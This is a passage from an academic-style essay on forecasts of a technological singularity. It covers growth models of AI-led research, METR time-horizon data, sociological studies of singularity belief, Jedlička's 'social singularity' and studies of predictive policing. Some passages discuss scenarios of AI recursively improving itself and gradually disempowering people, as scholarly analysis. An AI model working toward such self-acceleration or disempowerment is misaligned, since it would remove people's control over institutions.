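Economists have avoided relying on milestones by comparing research effort with its results. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, treats the growth of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Chip density kept doubling at a steady rate for decades, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini draw attention to the paper's estimate that research productivity in general halves about every thirteen years.

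Bloom and colleagues' finding implies that the curve for chips, Kurzweil's best example, was smooth because companies and governments kept hiring more researchers, not because of any property of the chips. If research productivity halves every thirteen years, the number of researchers has to double as often to keep growth constant, which cannot go on for long while population growth is slowing.

People who expect an intelligence explosion have a good reply, that AI systems could become the extra researchers. The growth equations show what this would take. Let $x$ be the capability of AI, and suppose that AI does all AI research, so that research effort rises in proportion to $x$. If ideas never got harder to find, $x$ would follow the hyperbola. Now suppose that research productivity falls in proportion to $x^b$, so that a larger $b$ means that ideas get harder faster. Then

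$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r x^{2-b}$$

With the same starting value and rate as before, the outcome depends on $b$:

| $b$ | Year 20 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | none |
| 0.5 | 4 | infinite in year 40 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 in year 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 12 in year 100 |

The threshold is $b = 1$, where each doubling of capability makes further progress exactly twice as hard. Below it growth is explosive, and above it capability keeps growing but more slowly than an exponential. This gives Chalmers's proportionality thesis a form that researchers could in principle measure. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find much more slowly in computer chips than in the American economy as a whole, so a figure for one field is a poor guide to another. The equation also includes only thinking. A laboratory needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and more thinking may not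 make up for a shortage of them.

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) centres on that problem of substitution. Nordhaus asked whether growth in computing could make the whole economy accelerate sharply. His answer depends on how easily information and computers can replace other inputs, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. Consider an economy with two equally important inputs, labour and computers, in which labour stays fixed and the number of computers grows a million-fold. Output less than doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, because the fixed supply of labour limits production, but rises about 42,000-fold if the elasticity is 1.25.

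The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* reports that Nordhaus used the higher value, 1.25, in a typical simulation, with labour constant and technology making capital 10 per cent more effective every year. Growth accelerates in this model, even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital, the fast-growing input, makes up more and more of the economy.

Nordhaus then used six tests to look for early signs of such a process in economic data. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, describes two of them. Productivity growth should speed up as the singularity approaches, but it was slowing. Capital's share of national income should climb towards 100 per cent, but American workers still received more than half of national income when he wrote. Four of the six tests found a trend opposite to the predicted one, and Nordhaus concluded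 that the singularity was not near, which the summary takes to mean not before 2100.

Nordhaus's tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) are the fairest in the dispute, because he stated beforehand what a singularity would look like in the statistics. They suit a slow process that spreads through the economy better than a sudden one that begins in a few laboratories, which might not show up in national accounts until it was well advanced. Nordhaus finished this work before language models were in wide use, so somebody should now repeat the tests with newer data.

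### Beliefs about history

Kurzweil and Modis looked at much the same data for years and did not come to agree. Kurzweil eventually said that they disagreed only about how long the S-curves would take to level off. Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute rests on beliefs about history that technical expertise cannot settle. They reduce it to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology in a form people could recognise, how much of the past predictions should be based on, and whether innovations will keep ahead of the obstacles to them.

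For the third question, they describe three possible worlds. If obstacles multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress continues steadily. If innovations make further innovations easier, and do so faster than new obstacles appear, a singularity results. They do not claim to know which world is the real one, and they allow that history may move from one to another.

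Fisher and Severini criticise sceptics as well as believers. A logistic curve suits a rabbit population in a fenced field, where the grass limits growth, but Modis applies it to the history of the universe and so assumes the ceiling he wants to demonstrate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curve and relied on surveys of AI experts instead. Fisher and Severini doubt that this helped, because the experts may have got their expectations from people like Kurzweil. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised.

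They are surely right about the second question. A forecaster cannot measure how much weight to give the Cambrian explosion when predicting the price of chips. But they give too little weight to the evidence on the third question. Modis's ceiling for American internet use was a belief about history, and it was wrong. Bloom and colleagues measured the obstacles in several industries. Technical experts cannot prove that a curve will continue for forty years, but they can often show that a particular curve has already bent, and such results should change people's beliefs about history.

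Fisher and Severini also blame their fellow historians and social scientists for treating long-run questions about technology as beneath them, which left people in the technology industry to answer those questions without academic criticism.

### Task lengths and AI-led research

The best-known curve of 2026 comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. The curve plots each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series from 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which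 lowered the recent values by up to 20 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute later found a doubling time of a little over four months for the stricter 80 per cent horizon.

Doubling times would shrink if progress were hyperbolic. They would also shrink if AI companies had found one good new method, and around 2024 the companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Only a series of further speed-ups could distinguish the two explanations, and METR's tests are near the limit of what they can measure. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

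A runaway curve in the horizon would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a constant chance $p$ of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its 50 per cent horizon is then about $0.69/p$ hours. This is roughly seven hours at 10 per cent an hour and 69 hours at 1 per cent, and it goes to infinity as $p$ falls towards zero. The graph would then show a singularity even though the model had only stopped making mistakes. Good human professionals might also have very long horizons by this definition.

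Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a single acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen steadily, by 14 or 15 points a year, up to and including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This is some evidence against a hyperbola, but it isn't strong, because the index's units come from its statistical model, and a straight line in those units could be a curve in others.

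Anthropic has published the figures closest to Good's loop. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. Even at face value, the figure implies only a modest speedup. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. It would go ten times as fast at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent, so nearly all the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected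 both results.

None of these figures measures $b$, the rate at which AI research gets harder. To estimate it, researchers would have to compare progress with all its inputs, which have been rising very fast. Tom's Hardware reported that four large technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Faster progress paid for by so much spending may hide a fall in research productivity, as it did with chips. It is therefore uncertain whether the loop could sustain itself if spending stopped growing. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is still a good reason to measure $b$ soon.

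### Tasks and human affairs

All these curves measure machine performance on tasks that somebody has defined and scored. Von Neumann's remark was about a break in human affairs, which is what most social scientists dispute. A model with a horizon of a month could transform a software company in a year but barely change a family court, depending on who adopted it and under what rules. The measurements are strong evidence that AI has not stalled, but they would support the claim of a social singularity only together with an account of how task performance changes institutions.

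Modis did offer an account of how society responds, and most sociologists would find it as hard to accept as Kurzweil's. He calls society a "super species" that regulates itself. American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades from the 1920s, however many cars there were, and he concluded that society had settled on a level it could tolerate. In his view, campaigners such as Ralph Nader, who attacked the car industry in the 1960s, unknowingly helped to maintain that level. He attributed the fall in deaths after 1980 to travellers switching to aeroplanes.

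Americans drove about twice as many miles in 2023 as in 1980, in cars with more than twice the horsepower, yet the rate of road deaths fell from about 22 per 100,000 people to about 12. Much of the decline came from seat belts, airbags, better roads, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine, and people had to fight for several of these. A curve of what cars could do would have risen steeply over those four decades, while the number of road deaths fell.

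## What belief in a coming singularity does to society

People act on forecasts long before anyone can check them. Someone who expects machines to overtake human beings by 2045 may pay to have her body frozen, move her savings into chip makers or campaign for a ban on such machines, and these choices affect other people even if the forecast never comes true. Some anthropologists, sociologists and scholars of religion therefore study the singularity as a belief that people and institutions hold, leaving aside whether it is right.

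### Apocalypse, cryonics and rival futures

*Apocalyptic AI*, by the scholar of religion Geraci (2008), finds the three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular science books on robotics and AI. Ancient believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected purified bodies to live in there. In the robotics books, the complaint is about the limits of the body, and technology supplies both the new world and the new body. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) attributes this dream to Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and their present-day successors.

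The resemblance may exist because American engineers absorbed the pattern from a Christian culture, or because they arrived at it independently, since everybody dies and few people want to. Geraci favours the first explanation. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract in ThePrint from his later book on India and the United States, traces the salvation that science promises to Christian theology. Comparing countries is a sensible way to test this, since people die everywhere but only some societies have a long Christian past.

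Anthropologists have studied what believers do as well as what they write. *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022) reviews research on the movement to overcome the limits of body and mind by technical means, including Farman's own work on cryonics, the cold storage of bodies for later revival. He argues that a purely religious reading of the movement misses what is new about it, such as what he calls suspended personhood. For example, the futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, has been stored at the American cryonics company Alcor since July 2000. A court would treat him as dead, but the company calls him a patient, and neither Christian burial nor ordinary medicine has an existing category for him.

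Farman also describes believers who differ considerably from one another. Anya Bernstein studied Russian transhumanists, who draw on pre-revolutionary esoteric movements and Soviet science. She found them more collective and family-minded than the Americans, and divided over whether a mind can exist without a body. Jon Bialecki studied Mormon transhumanists, who have themselves noticed that their church and the transhumanist movement both hope to raise the dead and believe that humans can become gods. The anthropologist Beth Singler found religious language about AI well outside these groups, in social media posts by people who felt "blessed by the algorithm" after a piece of luck online.

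Even in the United States, believers differ in how they imagine the posthuman future. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards and identified three conceptions of that future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. Social scientists who object to treating AI as a single thing should be equally wary of treating believers in the singularity as a single group.

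Farman thinks most transhumanists share a preference for the kind of intelligence that computers can carry. He points to Bostrom's influential list of existential risks, which includes a future where people survive but permanently lose the chance to become posthuman. Most people would not call that a catastrophe. Farman adds that the movement's members are overwhelmingly white and mostly Anglo-American, so a rather small part of humanity has been describing everyone's destiny.

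### From a subculture to institutions

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis co-founded Singularity University in California, although people inside and outside it have remarked that it is not a university and does not teach the singularity. MIT Technology Review's *For $14,000, a Weeklong Firehose of Silicon Valley Kool-Aid* (2017) describes the school teaching "exponential thinking" to 90 executives from finance, energy and other industries. One morning the futurist Paul Saffo asked them to name the most significant event of 1989, and somebody suggested the fall of the Berlin Wall. Saffo disagreed, and the audience murmured approval when he showed them the memo that first proposed the World Wide Web and said it had done more to change the world.

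The executives only had to accept ordinary technological determinism, not Kurzweil's date for the singularity. A reporter's account of one session can show what the course taught, but not what the executives did afterward.

STS scholars use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of the future that takes hold in institutions. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009, when they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as a regulator that kept a dangerous technology contained, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to build the nation. Both countries built reactors, but they expected different things from them and worried about different failures. Jasanoff and Kim later extended the concept beyond nation states. They define an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that many people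 share, institutions keep stable and people act out in public. It can appear in budgets, laws and school lessons.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the concept to OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that both construct imaginaries with much the same rhetorical strategy. He analyses two essays published within weeks of each other in late 2024, one by Altman. He also uses Stephen Hilgartner's idea of a vanguard vision, which a small group promotes before the wider public accepts it. The two essays are good evidence of such a vision, but to show that it has become an imaginary, researchers would have to find it in places the companies do not control, such as a finance ministry's growth forecasts or a school curriculum.

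According to Farman, mind uploading, neural implants and space colonies were once the concerns of a few ridiculed futurists, but he now finds it hard to distinguish transhumanist talk from that of military, scientific and financial institutions.

### Corporate power and talk of "humanity"

In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) gives the broadest political explanation of why the belief appeals to companies. He defines the singularity as the complete merger of human minds with machines, which would keep people relevant after AI surpassed them. He thinks this idea reflects rich executives' wish not to die. His examples include Calico, the company that Google's investment chief founded in 2013 to "solve" death, and the investor Peter Thiel's interest in cryonics.

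Davis then connects this wish with the business corporation, which the law already treats as a person and which can outlive all its members. He draws on the geographer Joshua Barkan's argument that states created corporations, granted them rights without a citizen's duties, and so enabled them to undermine the state. Davis goes beyond law and defines sovereignty as the highest power, derived from nobody else. He concludes that general AI would help corporations claim that power, because the companies pursuing general AI also run the networks through which people work, shop and talk.

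The link between AI and corporate power is plausible, but Davis does little to establish the link to immortality. He relies on published statements and press reports rather than interviews or company records, and his definition leaves out Good's and Chalmers's versions, which do not require people to merge with machines. Some of his examples are also weak. He mentions Google's self-sufficient barges as possible territory for corporate nations, but Google said they would be floating showrooms and then abandoned them. A desire for eternal life does not explain the views of people who expect AI to kill everyone. Amodei's request for legal speed limits is also hard to reconcile with a bid to escape the state, though Davis could reply that a company may gain more from helping to write the law than from moving to sea.

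Garibay-Petersen and colleagues read 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, most from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who expected catastrophe and five by critics of both camps, while three presented several views. They take their theory from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who observed that some political concepts raise expectations beyond what experience supports and help bring about the future they describe.

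Enthusiasts and catastrophists both write about "humanity" as if a software investor and a badly paid data labeller had the same things to hope for or fear. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues think this makes it harder for those who lose most to organise, because a political movement needs to know whom it represents. Both camps also describe AI as an agent, which hides the people responsible. In an example from the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, a woman rejected by a sexist hiring program is subject to the power of those who wrote the program and those who chose to use it. The camps differ on economic questions. Enthusiasts want companies to compete freely, while catastrophists want rules to prevent extinction but pay less attention to jobs.

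The most important finding is that both camps describe AI as moving fast along a single path and say people must act at once. An emergency leaves little time for parliamentary debate and favours the few who seem to know what to do, who in this case often work for the AI companies. Talking about AI this way therefore makes it a political issue while also taking it out of ordinary politics.

The force of this criticism depends on whether the urgency is justified. If a river is about to flood a town, the council should not spend six months on consultation. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues recognise this and say that the deadlines lacked a solid technical basis. But much of their technical evidence concerns the failings of GPT-4 and similar models, such as poor arithmetic and weak performance on unfamiliar programming problems, and later models are much better at both. Their account of how emergency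 talk affects democracy is more convincing than their reasons for thinking that there was no emergency.

### The bank run and the chip industry

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton explained with a bank run how a belief can make itself true. Suppose a bank has taken $100 million in deposits. It keeps $10 million in cash and has lent out $90 million in sound mortgages, which it could sell in a hurry for only 80 per cent of their value. If customers trust the bank, everyone gets paid. If they all come on the same day, the bank can raise

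$$10 + 0.8 \times 90 = 82 \text{ million dollars}$$

and those at the back of the queue lose $18 million. A customer who knows that the rumour is false still has good reason to run, because the others may believe it. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Performativity is a broader idea than the self-fulfilling prophecy because it also covers descriptions that were never false and descriptions that prevent what they describe. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a formula that economists published in 1973 for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. As traders began to use the formula, market prices moved closer to the prices it predicted. They moved away again after the crash of 1987, so a description can also stop shaping what it describes.

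Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, is a case closer to the singularity. From the 1990s, the chip industry published joint roadmaps based on continued doubling. Makers of lenses or chemicals could use them to see what their customers would need several years later, and a company that planned for slower progress risked missing the market. The forecast helped coordinate the growing research effort that kept the doubling steady.

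But a forecast can only bring about what is possible. Any bank that lends out its deposits will close if enough depositors fear it will fail and withdraw their money. Belief in alchemy funded centuries of laboratory work but produced no gold, because no furnace can turn lead into gold. Belief in a singularity can supply money, talent and political permission, which may bring about an intelligence explosion sooner if one is feasible, but cannot stop AI research from getting harder.

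### Jedlička's social singularity

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is the fullest attempt to build these ideas into forecasts about AI. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes two scenarios published in 2025 in which AI brings disaster slowly. In the first, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations accumulate until they converge and society collapses. In the second, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues call "gradual disempowerment", AI replaces people first as workers, then as makers of culture and participants in the state, and institutions slowly stop serving people because they no longer depend on them.

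Jedlička gives both scenarios credit for including the economy, culture and politics. His complaint is that their feedback runs in only one direction. Each harm makes the next more likely, and hardly anyone fights back. He proposes several social mechanisms, by which he means recurrent causal processes, that could divert such a slide:

- *Interpretation.* People respond to what they think AI is doing. After a round of redundancies, it may matter less whether AI caused them than whom the public blames.
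- *Mobilisation.* People who share an interpretation can organise. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing radicals who have lost theirs, so that each movement strengthens the other.
- *Lock-in.* Early decisions become hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of track, and an AI company's early choices about training and openness may bind its successors in a similar way.
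- *Divergence between regimes.* The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and welfare systems, so AI will spread through them at different speeds.
- *Attachment and reactance.* Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. Other people may feel that such machines threaten their freedom, and resist them in order to restore it.

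He derives the idea of a social singularity from these mechanisms. This is a break in society caused by the expectation that the technological singularity is approaching. It begins when people act as though the threshold were inevitable or already close, and their reactions become strong enough to change how others develop, use or govern AI. The social singularity can therefore come first. It may prevent the technological one, making the forecast self-defeating, or it may not.

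Jedlička does not try to date the break, and he cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds as one reason for caution. Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square. One will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to ninety-nine, so all hundred end up rioting. But if the person who would have joined after one rioter now needs two, only the first person riots, even though the two crowds would look almost identical in an opinion survey.

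Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that their scenarios are warnings about what happens if people do not react, so a reaction that prevented them would mean the warnings had worked. They could also question whether resistance would work. Strikes succeed because employers need workers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. If AI did the work and the policing, people could be as angry as the Luddites but have much less bargaining power. Jedlička expects the skilled professionals whom AI displaces to organise better than earlier workers did, but their skills give them little leverage once AI has the same skills.

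Some of Jedlička's own examples support his opponents' case. The Luddites failed to stop the machines they opposed. Attachment to AI companions would speed up disempowerment by making people welcome it. Competition between states, as Dafoe argues, could erode the differences between regimes. Jedlička concedes much of this, allowing that the gradual scenarios might hold for a long time before unrest broke out and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

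He argues convincingly that a smooth decline is only one of many possible paths, but he gives no good reason to think disempowerment itself is unlikely. His mechanisms can explain loyalty and revolt, revolution and its suppression, so almost any outcome would fit them. He leaves it to later research to specify when each mechanism prevails. Until someone does, the mechanisms are more useful for finding gaps in a forecast than for making one.

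Jedlička is most interested in revolts, but the definition also applies to other cases. To the extent that hopes of far more powerful AI explain technology companies' heavy investment in 2026, expectation is already changing the course of AI development by speeding it up. The pauses of 2026 fit the definition less well, because they mostly followed things that AI agents had actually done. Jedlička sets no threshold for a "discontinuity", so it is hard to say whether a very large investment boom counts as one.

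### Origins, motives and truth

None of this research shows that the singularity will not happen. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories, partly because they reminded him of Genesis. They did resemble Genesis, but in 1965 astronomers reported the faint radiation that the big bang theory had predicted. The parallels Geraci draws with the apocalypse are equally weak evidence against Kurzweil's predictions.

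Parallels between the singularity and other ideas are also easy to find. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, interprets the singularity as a projection of late capitalism but also likens it to classical Marxism, since both see history as leading to a utopia. *Waiting for the Singularity* (2026), a paper for a religious studies conference, suggests that projections of AI's future come less from the technology than from how people imagine themselves. That may be true of many projections, including some that will turn out to be right.

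Usefulness to the believer proves just as little, though it can weaken a believer's testimony. Let $S$ mean that a singularity is coming and $F$ that an AI executive forecasts one. By Bayes's rule, a listener who hears the forecast should multiply the odds of $S$ by

$$\frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(F \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Suppose a listener thinks a singularity is 20 per cent likely, or odds of one to four. If executives have insight that makes them three times as likely to forecast a singularity when one is coming as when one is not, their forecast should raise the odds to three to four, or about 43 per cent. If they would make the forecast in either case because it attracts investors, the listener should stay at 20 per cent. Davis's work on motives is relevant to this calculation, as is the worry that experts picked up their expectations from Kurzweil. But these are reasons to discount testimony,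 not arguments or measurements, so Chalmers's premises and METR's data still have to be answered on their merits.

The same discount applies to the critics' claims, since they also have careers and disciplines to defend. Studies of the belief's effects do not depend on the belief being false. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues could be right that talk of an emergency weakens democracy even if a singularity were due next year, just as a true rumour can start a bank run.

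### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Such critics accept a company's claims about what its product can do but present the effects as harmful, so a boast about influencing millions of users becomes a warning about mind control. This criticism still makes the company look powerful, and it makes the critic's subject seem important.

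Religion News Service quotes a similar charge by the science writer Adam Becker, that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. It would be another genetic fallacy to disbelieve the prediction for this reason, but researchers could test the charge as a claim about effects, for instance by checking whether warnings of extinction are followed by more investment in AI companies or by stricter laws.

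Critics who have no interest in superintelligence can make the same mistake. Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty*, argue that people who call for regulation and ethical frameworks often present AI as a single autonomous force, without saying which technology they mean or whose it is. Suchman similarly objects to critics treating AI as one thing, while Vinsel objects to their exaggerating what it can do.

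Vinsel's objection applies to Davis, who calls general AI a distant possibility but then describes an eternal corporate sovereign that depends on it. This attributes to the companies a plan even grander than the ones they announce. The objection applies less to Jedlička, because his social singularity requires only that people expect powerful AI, whether or not anyone can build it. He also assumes that these expectations will be strong enough to split societies into hostile camps, though the protests he cites are still small.

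Vinsel proposes that critics find out what a technology does before warning about it. For example, a critic who fears that an algorithm now directs a police force should first check how often officers use the program.

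## How a specific situation is studied

To find out how often officers use a program, a researcher has to go to the police station, and what happens there depends on much besides the program. The researcher is then studying a sociotechnical situation, a bounded setting in which people, rules, data and machines work together and shape each other. A good study traces who or what makes the decision at each step, and compares what people do with what the designers expected. The classic example is a study of people using a photocopier.

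### Suchman's photocopier

Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who questions whether "AI" names a thing, joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto as an intern in 1979 to write her doctoral thesis. *Making Work Visible* (Szymanski and Whalen, 2011) calls the resulting 1987 book influential. The thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), began with customers complaining that a large copier was "too complicated", which baffled its designers. Suchman watched people use it in offices for about 20 hours and ended up as confused as they were. She then filmed first-time users of a version with a computerised help system. Some worked in pairs, which was useful because two people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is going on.

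The help system worked from a plan. It asked what the user wanted to copy and how, selected a matching procedure and displayed the instructions in stages. Sensors registered some of the user's actions, such as closing a cover. When the last action on a display took effect, the next display appeared.

Suchman transcribed the films in four columns. The first listed what users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second listed the few actions it could detect. The third listed what the machine then did, and the fourth gave the designers' reason for it. Only the two middle columns showed events that were available to both the users and the machine.

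This layout shows how the trouble arose. Suppose a display asks for three actions and only the last one has a sensor. A user who gets the first action wrong but completes the last will see the next display and reasonably assume she has done everything right. Suchman calls this a garden path, a misunderstanding that comes to light only later, when its source is hard to find. In a false alarm, the user wrongly concludes that something has failed. A colleague standing beside the copier could have prevented both misunderstandings by listening to what the user was saying to herself.

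Cognitive scientists of the time generally explained action as carrying out a plan in the actor's head. Suchman concluded that people work out what to do in the circumstances they meet, and that a plan is only one of the things they use to do so. She called this situated action. A shopping list shows what to buy, but not how to find the beans or choose between brands. She argued that even a navigator who has charted his course has to respond to wind and current as they come, and that the chart makes the voyage look more orderly than it was.

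Suchman's films are strong evidence that this particular plan did not describe what users did. They are weaker evidence about plans in general, because a system with few sensors could fail even if people did act by carrying out better plans of their own. She therefore also relied on research into conversation, where speakers settle who talks next as they go and clear up misunderstandings when they notice them.

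### Five abstraction traps

The copier's designers had left out most of the user's surroundings to make their problem manageable. Programmers call this abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, identify five traps that researchers can fall into when they use abstraction to try to make machine learning fair. Their main example is software that judges consult in bail decisions to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date.

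- *Framing.* The designers model the software but not the judge. Even if the software treats two groups equally, the court may not, because judges follow its advice in some cases and ignore it in others.
- *Portability.* Someone takes a tool designed for one social setting and uses it in another, where it misleads or does harm.
- *Formalism.* The designers reduce fairness to a formula, although the law often cares about reasons. An employer who dismisses a woman because of her race breaks the law, while one who dismisses her for stealing does not, and the outcome is the same.
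- *Ripple effect.* The designers overlook how the tool changes its setting. Judges who see a risk score at every sentencing may come to care more about preventing new crimes than about rehabilitation, because only the risk has a number.
- *Solutionism.* Nobody asks whether the problem needs software. A text message the day before the hearing might bring more defendants to court than any risk score.

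The portability trap is hard to avoid because programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning also encourages reuse by grouping problems by type of task. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no classifications, so the same algorithm can be used for all three. Some researchers have designed a "wrapper" meant to make any classifier fair.

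The same mistake has different consequences in different places. If a program that screens job applications lets a weak candidate through, the employer wastes an hour on an interview, but if it rejects a good candidate, that person has no second chance. In a bail hearing, the worse mistake is to label a harmless person dangerous, because that person goes to jail. Society has to decide how to balance these errors, and it can't use the same formula for hiring and bail.

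Selbst and colleagues add that a tool may not transfer even from one court district to the next. Engineers have methods for adapting a model to new data, but these treat the new setting as a shift in the statistics and don't account for a change in what the data mean. For example, most people who miss a hearing in one county may be trying to escape justice, while most in another may have had their bus cancelled. Designers who avoid the other traps by fitting a tool closely to one court therefore make it less suitable for the next.

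The argument draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how anyone would meter the electricity and pay for it. Akrich called such built-in expectations about users a script. Selbst and colleagues infer that a script will always break down when a technology moves to a new setting. This is too strong as a general rule, since plenty of software works well in countries its makers have never visited. It is more plausible for fairness, which depends on local law and custom. Other properties may transfer better. A mathematical model of earthquake aftershocks has forecast crime better than police analysts did in both Los Angeles and Kent.

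### From an incident to a map

Police forces have used such models for predictive policing, or forecasting from data where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Kaufmann's 2017 post drew only general conclusions from her interviews about it. Her later chapter, *Who connects the dots?* (Kaufmann, 2019), gives the details, covering seven software models and eleven interviews with experts, police staff, developers and programmers. She would have preferred to watch people at work, but that would have meant travelling to three continents. Suchman thought interviews were a poor record of action because people leave out the passing circumstances that guided them. Interviews are good enough for comparing how developers think, but less reliable for learning what happens in a patrol car.

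Crime forecasts are based on what the police record. One of Kaufmann's interviewees pointed out that his program used only incidents that had led to a formal report, and nothing an officer learned by chatting to a woman on her doorstep. A crime enters the data only if somebody tells the police about it, an officer decides that it counts, and the form has space for the relevant facts. A police officer estimated that about 20 per cent of his colleagues entered 80 per cent of the information in the database. An empty area on the map may therefore mean that little crime happens there or that officers record little of it.

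The next step is to choose the program's parameters, the factors it takes into account. The client decides what to forecast, criminologists suggest factors, programmers translate them into code and police officers approve the result. The developers disagreed about how much data to use. One wanted to connect every available database, while others were content with the type, place and time of each crime. Another thought that sales of headache medicine might be relevant, but added that probably nobody should collect such data.

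The program then makes forecasts for a past period in which the programmers know what happened, and adjusts its settings over millions of attempts. In one program, the phases of the moon proved useful, perhaps because people can see more on bright nights. People do less of the work at this stage, since the program tests and drops parameters without anyone approving each change. Kaufmann wrote in 2017 that people often decide on the parameters, but this was true mainly of the first set.

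The people involved do not always accept responsibility for their choices. One developer said that cleaning up biased data would make the forecasts less accurate, and that policy makers should decide whether reducing the bias was worth the lost accuracy.

The aftershock model shows how a pattern becomes a map. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided each police area into squares 150 metres wide. The expected rate of crime in a square at time $t$ is

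$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu$ is the square's long-run rate, estimated from the past year, and each earlier crime, at time $t_i$, adds a temporary risk. On average each crime triggers $\theta$ others, and $\omega$ sets how quickly the added risk fades. The underlying idea is that crimes, like earthquakes, tend to come in clusters.

Suppose a quiet square has one crime every hundred days, so that $\mu = 0.01$ a day, with $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$. A burglary today triples the rate to 0.03. The rate then falls to 0.02 after a week and 0.011 after a month. A busier square with a steady rate of 0.025 would rank below the quiet one today but above it in three days.

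Every morning at four o'clock, the system recalculated the rates and mapped the twenty highest-ranking squares for each shift. Officers could not have known from the map that some of the numbers behind it were chosen for convenience. Mohler and colleagues made the squares 150 metres wide because that was the size of a city block in Foothill, a police division of Los Angeles, and then used the same size everywhere, including Kent. They say they also chose the one-year period subjectively.

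Other programs rank people. Aradau and Blanke, in the special issue that Kaufmann and Jeandesboz edited, argue that prediction with big data depends on the distances between data points. On this view, a person can attract attention because their data is close to that of known offenders, regardless of what they have done. One of Kaufmann's interviewees described a similar program that linked people to criminal groups even though no database listed them as convicts or suspects.

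### What officers do, and what comes back

In Los Angeles, patrol officers received the map on paper at roll call and were told to "get in the box" when they had time. They decided what to do there. The forecasts annoyed some of the officers in Kaufmann's study, who thought they knew better where crime would happen. One developer opposed continuous updates because officers would look at their phones instead of the street. Another said that a force that flooded every hot spot with patrols would be policing poor minority neighbourhoods, which was not what the software was for. He was relying on officers not to take the software too literally. The software does not enforce this expectation, which is a script in Akrich's sense.

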